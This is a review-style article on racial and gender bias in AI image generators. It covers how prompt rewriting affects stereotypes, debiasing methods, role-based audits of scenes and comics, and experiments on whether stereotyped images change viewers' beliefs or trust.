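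Google publishes even less about defaults. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) both advertise "historically accurate scenes", but neither gives figures on who appears when a prompt doesn't specify. Both refer readers to the cards of the underlying language models for more on safety.

### When the rewriting adds the stereotype

Rewriting can also make images more stereotyped. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (Alsudais, 2025) examines how DALL-E 3 depicts ordinary activities around the world. Alsudais asked for a couple from each of 208 countries cooking at home, and for a group from each country playing soccer in a park. These are marked prompts, but none mentions tradition. He saved the rewritten prompts that OpenAI's API returned.

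| | Cooking | Soccer |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten prompts containing "traditional" | 88.46% | 4.33% |
| Images with someone in traditional clothes | 52.88% | 27.4% |

The rewritten prompt for a Saudi couple specified traditional attire, a traditional dish and geometric patterns in the kitchen. The image model followed that prompt, so an auditor who saw only the picture could easily blame the model for details that the rewriting step had added.

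The rewriting doesn't fully explain the traditional clothes, though. The soccer percentages correspond to 9 rewritten prompts containing the word "traditional" and 57 images showing traditional clothes, so at least 48 images showed the clothes without the word in their prompts. Some of those prompts may have described the clothes in other words, but the image model probably has the association too. In the cooking scenario, 184 prompts contained the word but only 110 images showed the clothes, perhaps because "traditional" often described the food. Running the same rewritten prompts without the word would show how much it affects the images.

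Hidden instructions can influence an image without producing text that an auditor could read. Park and colleagues found that deleting a model's built-in instruction can weaken gender associations in the encoded prompt. Their test, which used 1,024 prompts and ten images per prompt from each model, also showed that naming one attribute can increase the skew in the others. For example, "a female civil engineer" often produced White women with blonde hair.

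A simple diversity rule that adds "female" to balance gender may therefore reduce the range of races shown. OpenAI noticed something similar in DALL-E 3. When a prompt described a guitarist as Asian, the violinist beside him tended to look Asian too, but describing the guitarist as African didn't have this effect.

Park and colleagues tried replacing the fixed instruction instead of deleting it. In their method, FairPro, the language model first works out which stereotypes a prompt might trigger, then writes a new instruction that asks for variety only in what the user left open. A "female data engineer" stays female, while her age and ethnicity can vary. FairPro reduced demographic skew at every level of prompt detail and barely affected how well Qwen-Image followed prompts, with its score falling from 0.877 to 0.874. The method made generation 5% slower for Qwen-Image and 23% slower for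 another model, SANA 1.5.

### Does it work to ask for diversity?

Users can also add corrective wording themselves. Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, compared plain prompts, such as "A CEO in an office", with versions that explicitly asked for diversity. They tested CEOs, nurses, software engineers, teachers and athletes in five models and made ten images per prompt, or about 500 in total. At least two people labelled each image. Averaging the published percentages over the five occupations gives this:

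| Model | Women, plain prompt | Women, diversity prompt | White, plain prompt | White, diversity prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 64% | 72% | 4% | 16% |
| Imagen 4 | 58% | 84% | 66% | 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 57% | 60% | 76% | 42% |
| SDXL Turbo | 40% | 78% | 66% | 0% |
| Grok-2 Image | 40% | 82% | 68% | 8% |

The extra wording changed who appeared, but it often replaced one uniform group with another. With the diversity prompt, all of SDXL Turbo's nurses were Black and all of its teachers were Asian. The model seems to have treated "diverse" as "not White" and applied one group to each job. Bianchi and colleagues suspected much the same of Stable Diffusion in 2022.

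The study is a small pilot with ten images per prompt, so even a result of 100% is compatible with a true rate of about 70%. Its race percentages also leave out the few people labelled Latino or Middle Eastern. In the DALL-E 3 row, only 4% of people were White with plain prompts, compared with 90% in OpenAI's own test. Raza and colleagues used the API, while OpenAI's figures are for DALL-E 3 when a chat model calls it. Differences in how the prompts were rewritten could explain part of the gap, but neither source tested this.

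Language models can write the corrective wording too. For Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, GPT-4o refined 100 prompts about nationalities, occupations and adjectives such as "rude". "A photo of a Bangladeshi person", for example, became a portrait of a confident, smartly dressed Bangladeshi person in a city. DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stability AI Core each made four images per prompt before and after the change. GPT-4o then answered a list of questions about each set of images, such as whether the clothing or the skin tone reinforced a negative stereotype. The score is simply the share of questions it answered with yes:

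stereotype index = stereotypes found ÷ questions asked

The average index fell by 61% for nationalities (from 0.36 to 0.14), 69% for occupations (from 0.35 to 0.11) and 51% for adjectives (from 0.37 to 0.18).

These reductions probably overstate the improvement, because GPT-4o both wrote the refined prompts and graded the results. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 90 image sets and agreed with GPT-4o's answers about 88% of the time. This supports the grading somewhat, but they used the same list of questions. The refined prompts also changed the scenery more than the people. A musician was still shown as a Black man with a guitar, though now at a public concert, and dietitians were still all women.

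After refinement, the index for "A photo of a felon" fell from 0.77 to 0.33, but the researchers concede that the new images seemed to stray from the subject. This is hard to avoid, because a rewrite that removes every cue, such as a cell or a uniform, leaves a picture of an ordinary person. It would be better to keep the cell and vary who is in it, but the index doesn't particularly reward this, because it counts clothes and skin tone alike.

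Barve and colleagues also interviewed 17 people in the United States. Participants described or sketched what they expected for several prompts, then saw the images without knowing that a computer had made them. They often found stereotyped images closer to what they had in mind, even when they said they wanted more diversity. One participant expected a Bangladeshi person to have a beard and dark skin, but was disappointed to see no men among the "beautiful" people. Preferences were almost evenly split across 153 direct comparisons. Participants preferred the refined images 72 times and the originals 66 times, and had no clear preference 15 times.

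Closeness to expectations is a poor measure of quality because a widespread stereotype is, more or less by definition, what many people expect. Programs that score how well an image fits its prompt can have the same problem. Alsudais tried three such programs on his cooking images, and all three gave higher scores to couples in traditional clothes, which the prompt hadn't requested. GPT-4.1 mini gave these couples an average of 85.3 out of 100, compared with 76.4 for the others. A developer who tuned a model to raise such scores could make it more stereotyped without noticing.

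Corrections can also fail on prompts that nobody tested. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) introduces a program that looks for readable prompts that produce strongly skewed images. It found wordings that produced up to 76% men in versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other researchers had already balanced on hand-written prompts. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* reports that rewriting prompts with language models made images more varied in SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, but it worked less well for disability and sometimes departed from what the user wanted when the original prompt was elaborate.

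### Repair or interference?

Critics of these measures object mainly to losing control over the images. Popular AI collects complaints from users, including one from a developer who asked for a child named Kate cooking with her friends. The rewritten prompt gave the children Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern identities. Someone making a storyboard found that a character's ethnicity changed from one picture to the next. These are anecdotes, so they don't show how often such problems occur.

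Popular AI also cites a Microsoft Research summary of an experiment in which 1,891 people tried to reproduce target images. People did better with DALL-E 3 than with DALL-E 2, but automatic prompt rewriting removed 58% of that advantage. As Popular AI acknowledges, the experiment tested rewriting in general rather than diversity rules, but it's still good evidence that rewriting hinders people who have a specific image in mind.

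One argument for intervening, made by Raghavan, is that someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. Without intervention, a model may never show a Black doctor, which the user didn't ask for either. Any image of Kate's friends has to give them some skin colour, and if the rewriter doesn't specify it, it will depend on the training data.

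Much of the disagreement goes away when prompts that leave race open are treated separately from those that don't. If a prompt leaves race open, adding variety doesn't override anything the user said. If the user or the historical setting has fixed it, changing it is an error, as is changing a character halfway through a storyboard. The Gemini soldiers were an error of this kind, so they aren't an argument against showing dog walkers of different races.

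Crime prompts are harder to handle. A rule that assigns ancestry at random would balance ancestry across a thousand pictures of criminals, but most users ask for one. Some of them would receive a picture of a Black criminal because a program meant to make images fairer had written "Black" into the prompt. Leaving the word out doesn't help if the image model draws a Black man anyway. A rewriter could sometimes avoid the problem by turning the figure away from the viewer, as Hutchinson and colleagues suggested, or by asking the user what the picture is for.

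Unlike both camps, Alenichev and his colleagues urge people to treat biased images as signs of inequality that society has to address, and not only as technical glitches. They may well be right about the cause, but developers still have to decide what their systems should show in the meantime.

*Who Defines Fairness?* proposes making the rule visible. The user picks a target, such as equal shares or national statistics, and a language model writes versions of the prompt in those proportions. The system saves the target, its sources and a confidence score, so anyone can later check the images against them:

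alignment error = sum over all groups of (observed share − target share)²

If the target is a third each of light, medium and dark skin, a set of images with 80%, 15% and 5% has an error of 0.33, and one with 40%, 35% and 25% has an error of 0.01. The researchers expect that there are no reliable statistics for "someone living in poverty", so the system uses equal shares of the six Fitzpatrick skin types instead. This target is debatable for poverty, but users can at least see it and choose another.

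### What an auditor can check

An auditor who can read the rewritten prompts can separate the rewriter's choices from the image model's. Suppose an API returns its rewritten text for 100 requests for "a homeless person":

| Rewritten prompt | Requests | Images of a Black person |
|---|---|---|
| Names a Black person | 20 | 19 |
| Names another group | 30 | 1 |
| Names no group | 50 | 30 |

Half of the images show a Black person, but the share is 60% when the rewriter leaves race open, so the rewriting partly hides a stronger default. The auditor could also compare how often the rewriter names a race for "a homeless person" and for "a person", to see whether the rewriting itself introduces a stereotype. Rewritten prompts that name no group still need to be checked for hints of one, such as a place or a style of dress.

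Factors other than the visible text may affect which images a user sees. The image model can have a further built-in instruction, a filter may discard some images after they are generated, and the app may rewrite prompts differently from the API.

When the rewritten prompt isn't visible, an auditor can still measure what users get on a given date and whether "a criminal" gives different results from "a person". The auditor can also test whether the product follows an explicit request, or a historical setting that leaves no room for variety. These tests don't show which part of the system caused the results, and the chatbot's explanation of its own image may be wrong. If ChatGPT shows mostly White burglars, the auditor can report that about ChatGPT, but can't conclude that the image model has no association between burglary and Black men.

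## Do findings from short prompts hold for scenes and stories?

Most audits so far used one-line prompts for a single person, but probably few people ask an image generator for "a criminal" and nothing else. A teacher might want a courtroom for a worksheet, and a novelist might want a burglar climbing through a kitchen window. Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) raise this objection about occupation prompts in *ContextBias*, though they give no data on what people type. Short prompts may overstate the problem if a model produces stereotypes only when the prompt gives little detail. They may also miss part of the problem, because a portrait of one person can't show which people the model depicts as robbers and which as victims.

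### Does a setting weaken the stereotype?

For each of 92 occupations, Kolli and colleagues varied the place and activity in the prompt. Some prompts named only the job, some put the person in a related place, such as a doctor in a clinic, and some put them in an unrelated place, such as a supermarket or a park. Four open models (FLUX.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image) generated 66,240 images, and GPT-5 mini recorded up to 30 features of each.

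The strongest gender skews changed little between the three kinds of prompt. Depending on the model, women made up 98–100% of the dancers and men 94–100% of the mechanics, and these shares differed between prompt types by at most 8 percentage points. The researchers chose these examples from more than 96,000 labels to illustrate skews that persist, so the examples show that a skew can persist when the scene changes, but not how often this happens.

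The study's headline result is that unrelated settings made the images more uniform. The researchers measured this with a score based on entropy:

concentration = 1 − (entropy ÷ highest possible entropy)

The score is 0 when all the options for a feature are equally common and 1 when every image shows the same one. When the researchers pooled all the jobs, the score rose from 0.452 without a setting to 0.499 in unrelated settings. But when they scored each job separately and averaged the results, it fell from 0.724 to 0.694.

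A setting can make the pooled images less balanced without making any one job more uniform. Suppose 90% of nurses are women and 90% of mechanics are men, so the pooled images are evenly split. If a supermarket setting lowers the share of women among nurses to 70% and doesn't change the share among mechanics, the pooled images become 60% male, although neither job has become more uniform. Kolli and colleagues interpret their results this way, as different jobs drifting towards a shared default. The study's 92 occupations include no criminal ones, so it can't show whether a setting changes who appears as a thief.

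The scenes in IMPLICIT-Bench cover more kinds of stereotype. About a third of the candidate scenes leaned towards a stereotype on Qwen-Image, and Dai and colleagues selected the benchmark's scenes from these. Their later test on new seeds implies a figure of about 29%. In the selected scenes, images from neutral prompts showed the stereotype about ten times as often as its opposite. So stereotypes do appear in scenes, but not in most of them. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* found that extra detail in a prompt can also bring a skew back in models that researchers have balanced.

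Ferreira (2024) used much longer prompts in *Using complex prompts to identify fine-grained biases in image generation through ChatGPT-4o*. ChatGPT wrote 80 very short stories, each about a pastor, a rapper, a judge or a poet. Half were neutral in mood and half were slightly negative. ChatGPT then turned each story into a description for DALL-E 3, which is now an old model.

The main character was a man in 76 of the 80 images and White in 72. All 20 pastors and all 20 judges were White men. Women appeared in the background of 60 images, and people who weren't White appeared in the background of 25. Of the eight main characters who weren't White, seven were rappers and one was a poet performing with musicians and dancers at a "cultural festival". Ferreira concludes that the setting made the largest difference to who appeared, but there are too few exceptions to be confident of this.

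In the courtroom scenes, both the judges and the accused were White. This is consistent with the results of Cordero and colleagues, who got mostly White criminals from the same image model. The scenes avoid showing a White judge sentencing a Black defendant, but Ferreira objects that leaving Black people out of the courtroom altogether only replaces one problem with another.

Ferreira suspects that long prompts got around OpenAI's measures for making images more diverse. That may be right, but the study did not test short prompts in the same system for comparison. Ferreira also submitted the stories in batches of ten, and noticed that repeating a task within one chat made the diversity measures more likely to fail. Crowded scenes were a problem even when the prompt specified how many men and women to show. A request for ten pastors, seven men and three women, produced 21 adults, including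 16 men and three women.

### Why a head count misses roles

Suppose a prompt asks for police officers questioning two men outside a shop that someone has just robbed. The prompt names no demographic group and doesn't say whether either man did it, but the picture still has to show one man in handcuffs, or both, or neither. If each of a hundred pictures showed one Black man and one White man, a head count by race would be perfectly balanced even if the Black man were the one in handcuffs every time.

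An auditor therefore has to record who does what in each picture, then count how often each person has each role. In this example, if the roles were split evenly, each man would be in handcuffs equally often. The auditor also has to consider what viewers will guess. If nobody is in handcuffs, but one man wears a hood and looks at the ground while the other talks calmly to an officer, many viewers will still think they know who the robber is.

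Midjourney's difficulty depicting Black African doctors treating White children, described in the section on poverty, is a real example. Michigan Public reported that some of the images generated from the prompt "doctors help children in Africa" showed giraffes or elephants next to the Black physicians.

A prompt can name the groups without making clear who has which role. Luo and colleagues wrote prompts for 11 kinds of social relation and used phrases such as "at left" to tie each identity to a role. All eight of the older open models they tested struggled with these prompts, especially those describing interracial couples.

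The labeller's own beliefs also have more influence when labelling roles. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested four models that read images, using matched pictures of people of different races and genders. One comparison of how the models linked race with crime showed no apparent bias. But when the models wrote stories about the pictures, all four associated the Black man with crime, and none associated the White woman with it. When shown pictures of Black people, one model also described a gun that wasn't there. These models are old, but a program with the same bias would be unreliable at identifying the robber in a scene.

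### One situation as a photo, a storyboard and a comic

Park, Min and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind FairPro, ran the most direct test of roles in *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*. They used 140 situations, half in English and half in Korean, about age, disability, gender, physical appearance, race and nationality, religion, and socioeconomic status. They left out family structure and four other topics that were hard to show or existed in only one language. Six models turned each situation into a realistic photo, a storyboard without text and a four-panel comic, producing about 2,400 images in total.

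In one situation, an optometrist and a truck driver agree to help raise money for their church. One runs several events and raises a lot of money, while the other mixes up the dates and is no help. The text doesn't specify which is which, and the model is instructed not to infer it from the order in which they appear.

A researcher then answered a question about each image, in this case who was incompetent. The image counted as biased if it showed the truck driver failing, counter-biased if it showed the optometrist failing, and neutral if the researcher couldn't tell, perhaps because the two were just standing beside a cake stall. Only one person labelled each image, but in a check on 390 images, different labellers agreed almost perfectly. An automated judge matched the human labels for only 69.5% of the images from proprietary models, so the team didn't rely on it.

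On average, 25.9% of the photos from the four proprietary models (GPT Image 1.5, GPT Image 2, Nano Banana 2 and Nano Banana Pro) were biased. The share was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for comics. Park and colleagues conclude that narrative formats, especially comics, amplify stereotypes.

Their detailed results support a weaker conclusion. The figures below are averages of those results over the four models and both languages, and they differ slightly from the headline figures.

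| Format | Biased | Counter-biased | Neutral | Biased share of images that weren't neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 26.4% | 11.1% | 62.5% | 70% |
| Storyboard | 36.9% | 25.3% | 37.8% | 59% |
| Comic | 44.3% | 37.5% | 18.2% | 54% |

The comics were biased more often than the photos mainly because they were less often neutral. A photo can leave unclear who failed, but a comic that tells the story almost has to show it. Even a model that assigned the roles at random in every comic would make half of them biased. When the photos did assign the roles, they followed the stereotype about 70% of the time, a much stronger lean than in the comics. In English, the comics were almost evenly split, with 42% biased and 41% counter-biased. In Korean, the figures were 46% and 34%.

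Someone who reads a hundred of these comics will still see more stereotypes, and many more images that go against the stereotype, than someone who looks at a hundred of the photos.

The images also gave different reasons for each character's failure, which a count of who failed doesn't capture. They showed the truck driver failing through confusion and incompetence, but the optometrist failing because of a busy schedule or a heavy workload. So even a counter-biased comic can portray the optometrist more favorably. These observations come from a close reading of the images, without counts. In a small test with videos, Google's Veo 3.1 made the truck driver the incompetent one in all four attempts, and OpenAI's Sora did so in two of four. One of the Veo videos added canned laughter after he failed.

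About 94% of the outputs from the two open models, FLUX.1-dev and SDXL, were neutral, largely because the models followed the prompts too poorly to show who had done what. Their near-zero biased shares therefore don't make them fairer.

### Who is in danger, and who helps?

Emergencies have clear roles even when the prompt doesn't mention a crime. In *EmergencyBias*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on six emergencies: a drowning by a river, a fall on a subway platform, a fall on a city street, an apartment fire, a car accident and a flood. Every prompt followed the same template, which asked for a "nearby person" reacting to the event and didn't mention helping. The models made 4,200 images of emergencies and 1,050 of matching calm scenes. Three language models then labelled the person in danger and the nearest bystander. Their majority labels for behaviour matched human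 labels about 88% of the time.

When the prompt described nobody's gender, age or looks, the two roles went to these people:

| | Person in danger | Nearest bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 85.7% | 69.0% |
| Older people | 7.9% | 3.4% |
| Light skin | 27.0% | 43.4% |
| Medium skin | 68.2% | 50.3% |
| Dark skin | 4.8% | 6.3% |

The person in danger was nearly always a man, so the images did not default to the stereotype of a man rescuing a woman. People with dark skin were rare in both roles, so there is no sign that the models disproportionately showed them as victims. Light skin was more common among bystanders than among people in danger. This could reflect an association between lighter skin and safety, but smoke, dirty water or poor light could also have made the victims' faces look darker.

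Tang and colleagues measured how far each group's share was from an equal split. The average distance rose from 13.8 percentage points in the calm scenes to 22.1 in the emergencies, so an audit that used only calm scenes would have underestimated the skew.

A second set of prompts gave the bystander a gender, an age or a regional origin. Men helped in 61.5% of the images and women in 55.6%, and the largest difference was in how often they stepped in physically. Bystanders with dark skin helped slightly more often (66.9%) than those with light skin (62.8%) or medium skin (62.3%). According to the paper's table, older people helped 64.9% of the time and middle-aged people 61.6%, although its text describes middle-aged people as the most likely to help.

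The models differ widely, which the averages don't show. The published scores imply that one gender helped about 2.6 times as often as the other in Seedream 5's images, compared with 1.1 times in GPT Image 1.5's. The scores don't show which gender helped more, though the overall figures suggest it was men.

The study covers who is in danger and who steps in, but not who gets rescued. A model might be more likely to show bystanders helping a woman in danger than a man in danger, or a light-skinned person than a dark-skinned one, and these figures wouldn't show it.

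### Who works and who poses?

A picture of one person can also give them an active or a passive role. In *Strike a POSE Auditing and Undoing Gender Depiction Bias in Text-to-Image Generation*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) asked four open models for "a realistic photograph of a man working as" each of 20 occupations, then for a woman doing the same job. Both pictures in a pair started from the same random noise, so only the word for the person's gender differed. Counting the men and women in these pictures would show no bias, because the prompts ask for equal numbers of each.

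A vision-language model described each picture under instructions not to mention gender, age or race. In pictures from all four image generators, the men were more often doing the job, looking down at their work and holding its tools, such as a hose or a gavel, while the women were more often idle or posing for the camera. The women also looked younger than the men in 79 of the 80 combinations of generator and job.

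The difference in posture between men and women appeared only when the prompt named an occupation, and it tended to be wider for occupations with few women. When the prompt asked only for "a man" or "a woman", both were shown posing, so a test limited to those prompts would have missed the difference.

"Men work, women pose" describes only a tendency, and its measured size depends on which vision-language model classifies the images. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, one model classified women as performing a task 6 percentage points less often than men, while another classified them as doing so 19 points less often.

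Chakraborty and colleagues traced the gap to the first 10–25% of the denoising steps, when the picture's layout forms. Their method uses the average of the predictions for "man" and "woman" during the early steps, then switches to the gender the user asked for. This removed 58–72% of the gap in posture, activity and objects that came from naming the job, and kept the requested gender in at least 95% of images. Part of the improvement came from showing men at work slightly less often.

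An earlier method, which steers each gender away from its stereotype, did worse. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, the individual differences added up to 129% of the original gap, even though the average score was close to zero. The average was low because some differences had reversed and cancelled out those that remained.

Pairs like these would also work for crime and poverty. In the audit of "a homeless person" sketched earlier, the auditor could compare who is asleep, begging or talking to a friend in the Black and White versions. None of the 20 occupations resembles homelessness, so the results for gender can't show whether race changes a homeless man's role in the same way.

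## Do stereotyped images change what viewers believe or choose?

Testing whether stereotyped images affect viewers takes experiments on people, because audits measure only the images. Existing experiments measure three possible effects: changes in what viewers believe about a group, which picture they pick for a leaflet or news story, and how much they trust AI. Evidence of one effect is weak evidence of the others, since someone can lose trust in an image generator without changing their mind about who commits crimes.

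### Beliefs about jobs and beards

AlDahoul and colleagues, who counted the criminals in SDXL's images, also ran four preregistered experiments (they published their plan before collecting data). They recruited Americans online and showed each participant six generated faces. Participants answered questions about each face, such as the person's age and race, and then a question about the whole group.

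| Final question | Stereotyped set | Varied set |
|---|---|---|
| What percentage of US chefs (or dietitians, or journalists) are White? | Six White people | One person from each of six racial groups |
| What percentage of US accountants (or mathematicians, or tailors) are men? | Six men | Three men and three women |
| What percentage of Middle Eastern men have beards? | Six bearded men | Men with varying facial hair |
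| What percentage of Middle Eastern women wear head coverings? | Six women with covered hair | Three with covered hair, three without |

For each question, another 135 people answered without seeing any faces. Compared with them, people who saw the varied set gave less stereotyped estimates on all four questions, and people who saw the stereotyped set gave more stereotyped estimates on every question except the one about White workers. Attributing the images to AI rather than to an artist made no significant difference.

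These results are better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size. The team planned the study to detect medium effects, of about half a standard deviation. Even with 135 people in each of two groups, a comparison would miss a true difference smaller than about 0.24 standard deviations more than half the time. The study could therefore have missed small effects both for the question about White workers and for the AI label.

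The set-up probably made the images more influential than they would be in ordinary life. Participants had to note each person's race or facial hair and then immediately estimate a percentage, which encourages treating the six faces as a sample. A less stereotyped estimate also isn't necessarily more accurate. Only one of the six chefs in the varied set was White, which is surely too low a share for the United States.

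In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) used a much briefer exposure. They asked Stable Diffusion for headshots of a financial manager, and 85% of the images showed White men. Their 100 participants repeatedly saw photographs of six real people, one man and one woman from each of three racial groups, and chose the one they thought most likely to be a financial manager. Between two rounds of this task, some participants saw the generated images, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, while the others saw abstract patterns.

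Participants who saw the managers chose a White man 32.4% of the time before seeing them and 38.2% after. In the other group, the share fell slightly, from 28.4% to 27.3%. The two changes differ by about 7 percentage points, or 0.46 standard deviations, but the confidence interval runs from 1 to 13 points. The researchers found the effect again in a follow-up. It appeared even though participants knew that an AI system had generated the managers.

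### When stereotyped images had no effect

Sim, Brigham and colleagues also studied generated images, with many more participants than Glickman and Sharot, and got a different result. *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias* (2025) reports three experiments with 1,881 Americans, who thought they were evaluating a new image generator. Participants chose prompts from a menu and got four SDXL images for each. Twelve of the prompts were occupations, half stereotypically male, such as "physicist", and half stereotypically female, such as "nurse". The researchers controlled how many of the four images showed women.

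Afterwards, participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words using two keys. Someone who links men with brilliance should sort faster when words for men and words for brilliance share a key. A score of 0 means no difference in speed, and a higher score means a stronger link between men and brilliance.

| Images for each occupation | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
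|---|---|---|---|
| None (only objects, such as books) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| None (no image task at all) | – | 0.18 | – |
| All four match the stereotype | 0.18 | – | – |
| At least three match the stereotype | 0.15 | – | – |
| Two women and two men | 0.22 | – | 0.17 |
| All four contradict the stereotype | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Stereotyped images didn't strengthen the link. When all four images matched the stereotype, the upper end of the confidence interval was an increase of about 0.16 standard deviations. Sim and colleagues suggest that the link was already too strong for a few more pictures to add much.

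They also conclude that images contradicting the stereotype can weaken the link, though they acknowledge that the third study didn't replicate this. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Compared with the group that saw only objects, the link was weaker by 0.29 and 0.13 standard deviations in the first two studies and stronger by 0.08 in the third. Only the first difference was statistically significant. The average reduction was 0.11, with a margin of error of about 0.12, so the true effect could be zero.

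People who used image generators more often also agreed more with sexist statements, but the images may not be the cause. Men scored higher on sexism in the first study, and if they also use image generators more, that could explain part of the link.

The three sets of experiments can all be right, because they measured different things. AlDahoul and colleagues, and Glickman and Sharot, asked about exactly what the pictures showed, such as who works as a financial manager. The third set involved a less direct inference, from a picture of a male physicist to the idea that men are more brilliant. Generated images seem to shift people's answers to a direct question asked soon afterwards, but there is much less evidence that they change more general attitudes.

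### What search results and crime news add

Image search is a close comparison because it also returns pictures of people in response to a few words. In a 2024 experiment published in *Nature*, participants worked with either text or Google images, then took a word-sorting test of gender stereotypes. According to PetaPixel's *Google Image Search Results are ‘Amplifying Gender Stereotypes’* (2024), those who had worked with images showed much stronger stereotypes than those who had used text, even three days later. This is better evidence of a lasting effect than the two studies that found an effect of generated images, because both tested people straight away. Sim and colleagues also describe a 2022 experiment by Vlasceanu and Amodio, in which people who saw stereotyped search results favoured men more in hiring decisions.

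So far, there is little evidence that generated images influence viewers less than search results do, even when viewers know that nobody photographed the scene. The AI label made no significant difference in AlDahoul and colleagues' experiments, and Glickman and Sharot's participants were influenced even though they knew the images were AI-generated.

*Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases* (2024) used three preregistered experiments with 1,800 participants to compare depictions that match stereotypes with depictions that contradict them. The images came from the media rather than from a generator. The study found that depictions contradicting stereotypes reduced bias.

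Evidence about crime comes mainly from television. Ding and colleagues cite several studies for the claim that prejudiced portrayals affect how audiences judge other people, including whom they blame. One of these studies, by Dixon and Azocar (2007), looked at the psychological effect of news programmes that overrepresent Black people as lawbreakers.

This research makes it plausible that generated pictures of Black thieves could do similar damage, but the comparison is loose. A news report describes a real event and a real suspect, and regular viewers see such reports for years. A generated burglar in an advert for door locks is part of the background, and most people will look at him for a second or two. The advert might still reach a lot of people, many of whom have already seen the same stereotype on the news, but nobody has measured how much one more picture adds to the effect.

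### Which picture gets published

A stereotyped image can also spread because people choose it. Gao, Xia and Zhong (2025) studied this in *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content*. They collected 1,110 images from ChatGPT, Midjourney and Canva in 2024 and found that the sets of images these tools offered reproduced and amplified gender and racial stereotypes. They then ran five preregistered experiments with 2,994 American adults.

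The more stereotyped images a set contained, the more likely people were to choose one, partly because there were more of them to choose from. Suppose a tool offers four pictures of a family, and three show a White couple with two children. Someone who picks at random will choose that kind of family 75% of the time. If people choose it 85% of the time, the other 10 points come from their preferences.

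Gao and colleagues found that both availability and existing biases affected people's choices. The finding about bias fits the interviews by Barve and colleagues, whose participants often found stereotyped images closer to what they had in mind.

Making people aware of the stereotypes could lead them to avoid ones they considered harmful, but it didn't make them less likely to choose ones they considered harmless. Offering fewer stereotyped images worked better and reduced both biased beliefs and biased choices.

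Warnings about stereotypes may discourage the use of stereotyped images of crime more than those of family. An editor who knows about the problem will probably hesitate over a picture of a Black shoplifter, but may see nothing wrong with another blonde mother holding a baby in a tidy living room, since no single picture of that kind insults anyone. Gao and colleagues' results suggest this difference, but people might not divide these particular images so clearly into "harmful" and "harmless."

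People may also be unaware that an image set has influenced them. Glickman and Sharot tested this with a different task, in which participants estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right and then saw a computer program's estimate. A biased program shifted their later estimates about as much as an accurate one did, but participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more.

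What people say they want is different from what the models give them. In their third study, Sim and colleagues asked participants how an image generator should depict men and women in different occupations:

- 44% wanted it to match the real proportions.
- 32.4% wanted equal numbers, whatever the real proportions.
- 18.3% said it didn't matter.
- 4% wanted it to go against the real pattern to help reduce inequality.
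- 1.3% wanted it to exaggerate the real pattern.

Only 1.3% of the people asked wanted what SDXL does. In its images, women made up 2% of software developers, compared with about 20% of real ones in the United States. But someone who needs one picture of a software developer never sees that percentage, so they have no reason to reject the picture because of it.

### Trust in the generator

Ding and colleagues' survey for *GLEaN* used stereotyped images but measured participants' views of AI, not stereotyping. The 291 Americans surveyed saw either the 40 merged portraits or a table with the gender balance and average skin tone for each prompt. Before and after, they rated their agreement with statements about AI on a five-point scale.

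| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust AI outputs | 3.64 | 3.13 |
| AI treats groups equally | 3.39 | 2.64 |
| AI has a positive impact | 3.48 | 3.30 |
| Developers build AI responsibly | 3.25 | 3.14 |

The first three declines were statistically significant. The largest, in the belief that AI treats groups equally, was about 0.6 standard deviations. Support for making companies audit their systems was high afterwards, at 4.12 out of 5, but the researchers hadn't asked about that beforehand.

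The portraits and the table changed people's views by similar amounts, though people spent about a third less time on the portraits. Republicans who saw the portraits were more concerned about the patterns than those who saw the table (3.90 versus 3.02). This may be a real advantage of the portraits, but it was one of only two significant differences in 114 such tests, and about one would be expected by chance.

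Everyone in the survey saw evidence of bias in AI-generated images, then answered questions about how skewed the images were before rating AI again. No comparison group saw unrelated material, so it's hard to tell how much of the decline in trust came from the evidence and how much from the questions. Losing some trust is also a reasonable response to these images, so it shouldn't be counted as a harm.

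Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Algorithmic bias in image-generating artificial intelligence*, tested whether people judge a skewed set of pictures differently when they think AI made it. They showed 495 participants pictures of either college students or older people, labeled as made by either AI or humans. Participants who saw students thought the pictures were less biased when they were labeled as AI-made. With pictures of older people, the AI label didn't reduce perceived bias, and participants reported more moral outrage when they thought AI was responsible.

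An AI label can therefore make people more forgiving or angrier, depending on who is in the picture, so it is an unreliable warning. This result doesn't conflict with AlDahoul and colleagues' finding about labels, because their participants were estimating facts about groups of people rather than judging whoever made the images.

### Criminals, homeless people and families

No published experiment seems to have tested whether generated images of criminals, homeless people or families change what viewers believe about them. AlDahoul and colleagues had images of criminals, as well as images for "poor", which mostly showed Black people, and for "parent", where White people were the largest group. But in their experiments they showed people images of chefs, accountants and beards. Ding and colleagues warn that the *GLEaN* portraits could reinforce stereotypes if people see them without an explanation.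 Participants in the *GLEaN* survey noticed that the criminals in the portraits had darker skin, but they weren't asked what they thought about real criminals.

The results for jobs may not apply here. Most people have probably never thought about how many dietitians are White, so six pictures may be the best information they have. Beliefs about race and crime are much older and more emotional. A picture might therefore do less to change them, as Sim and colleagues suspect of the link between men and brilliance, or it might have a stronger effect because it confirms a fear.

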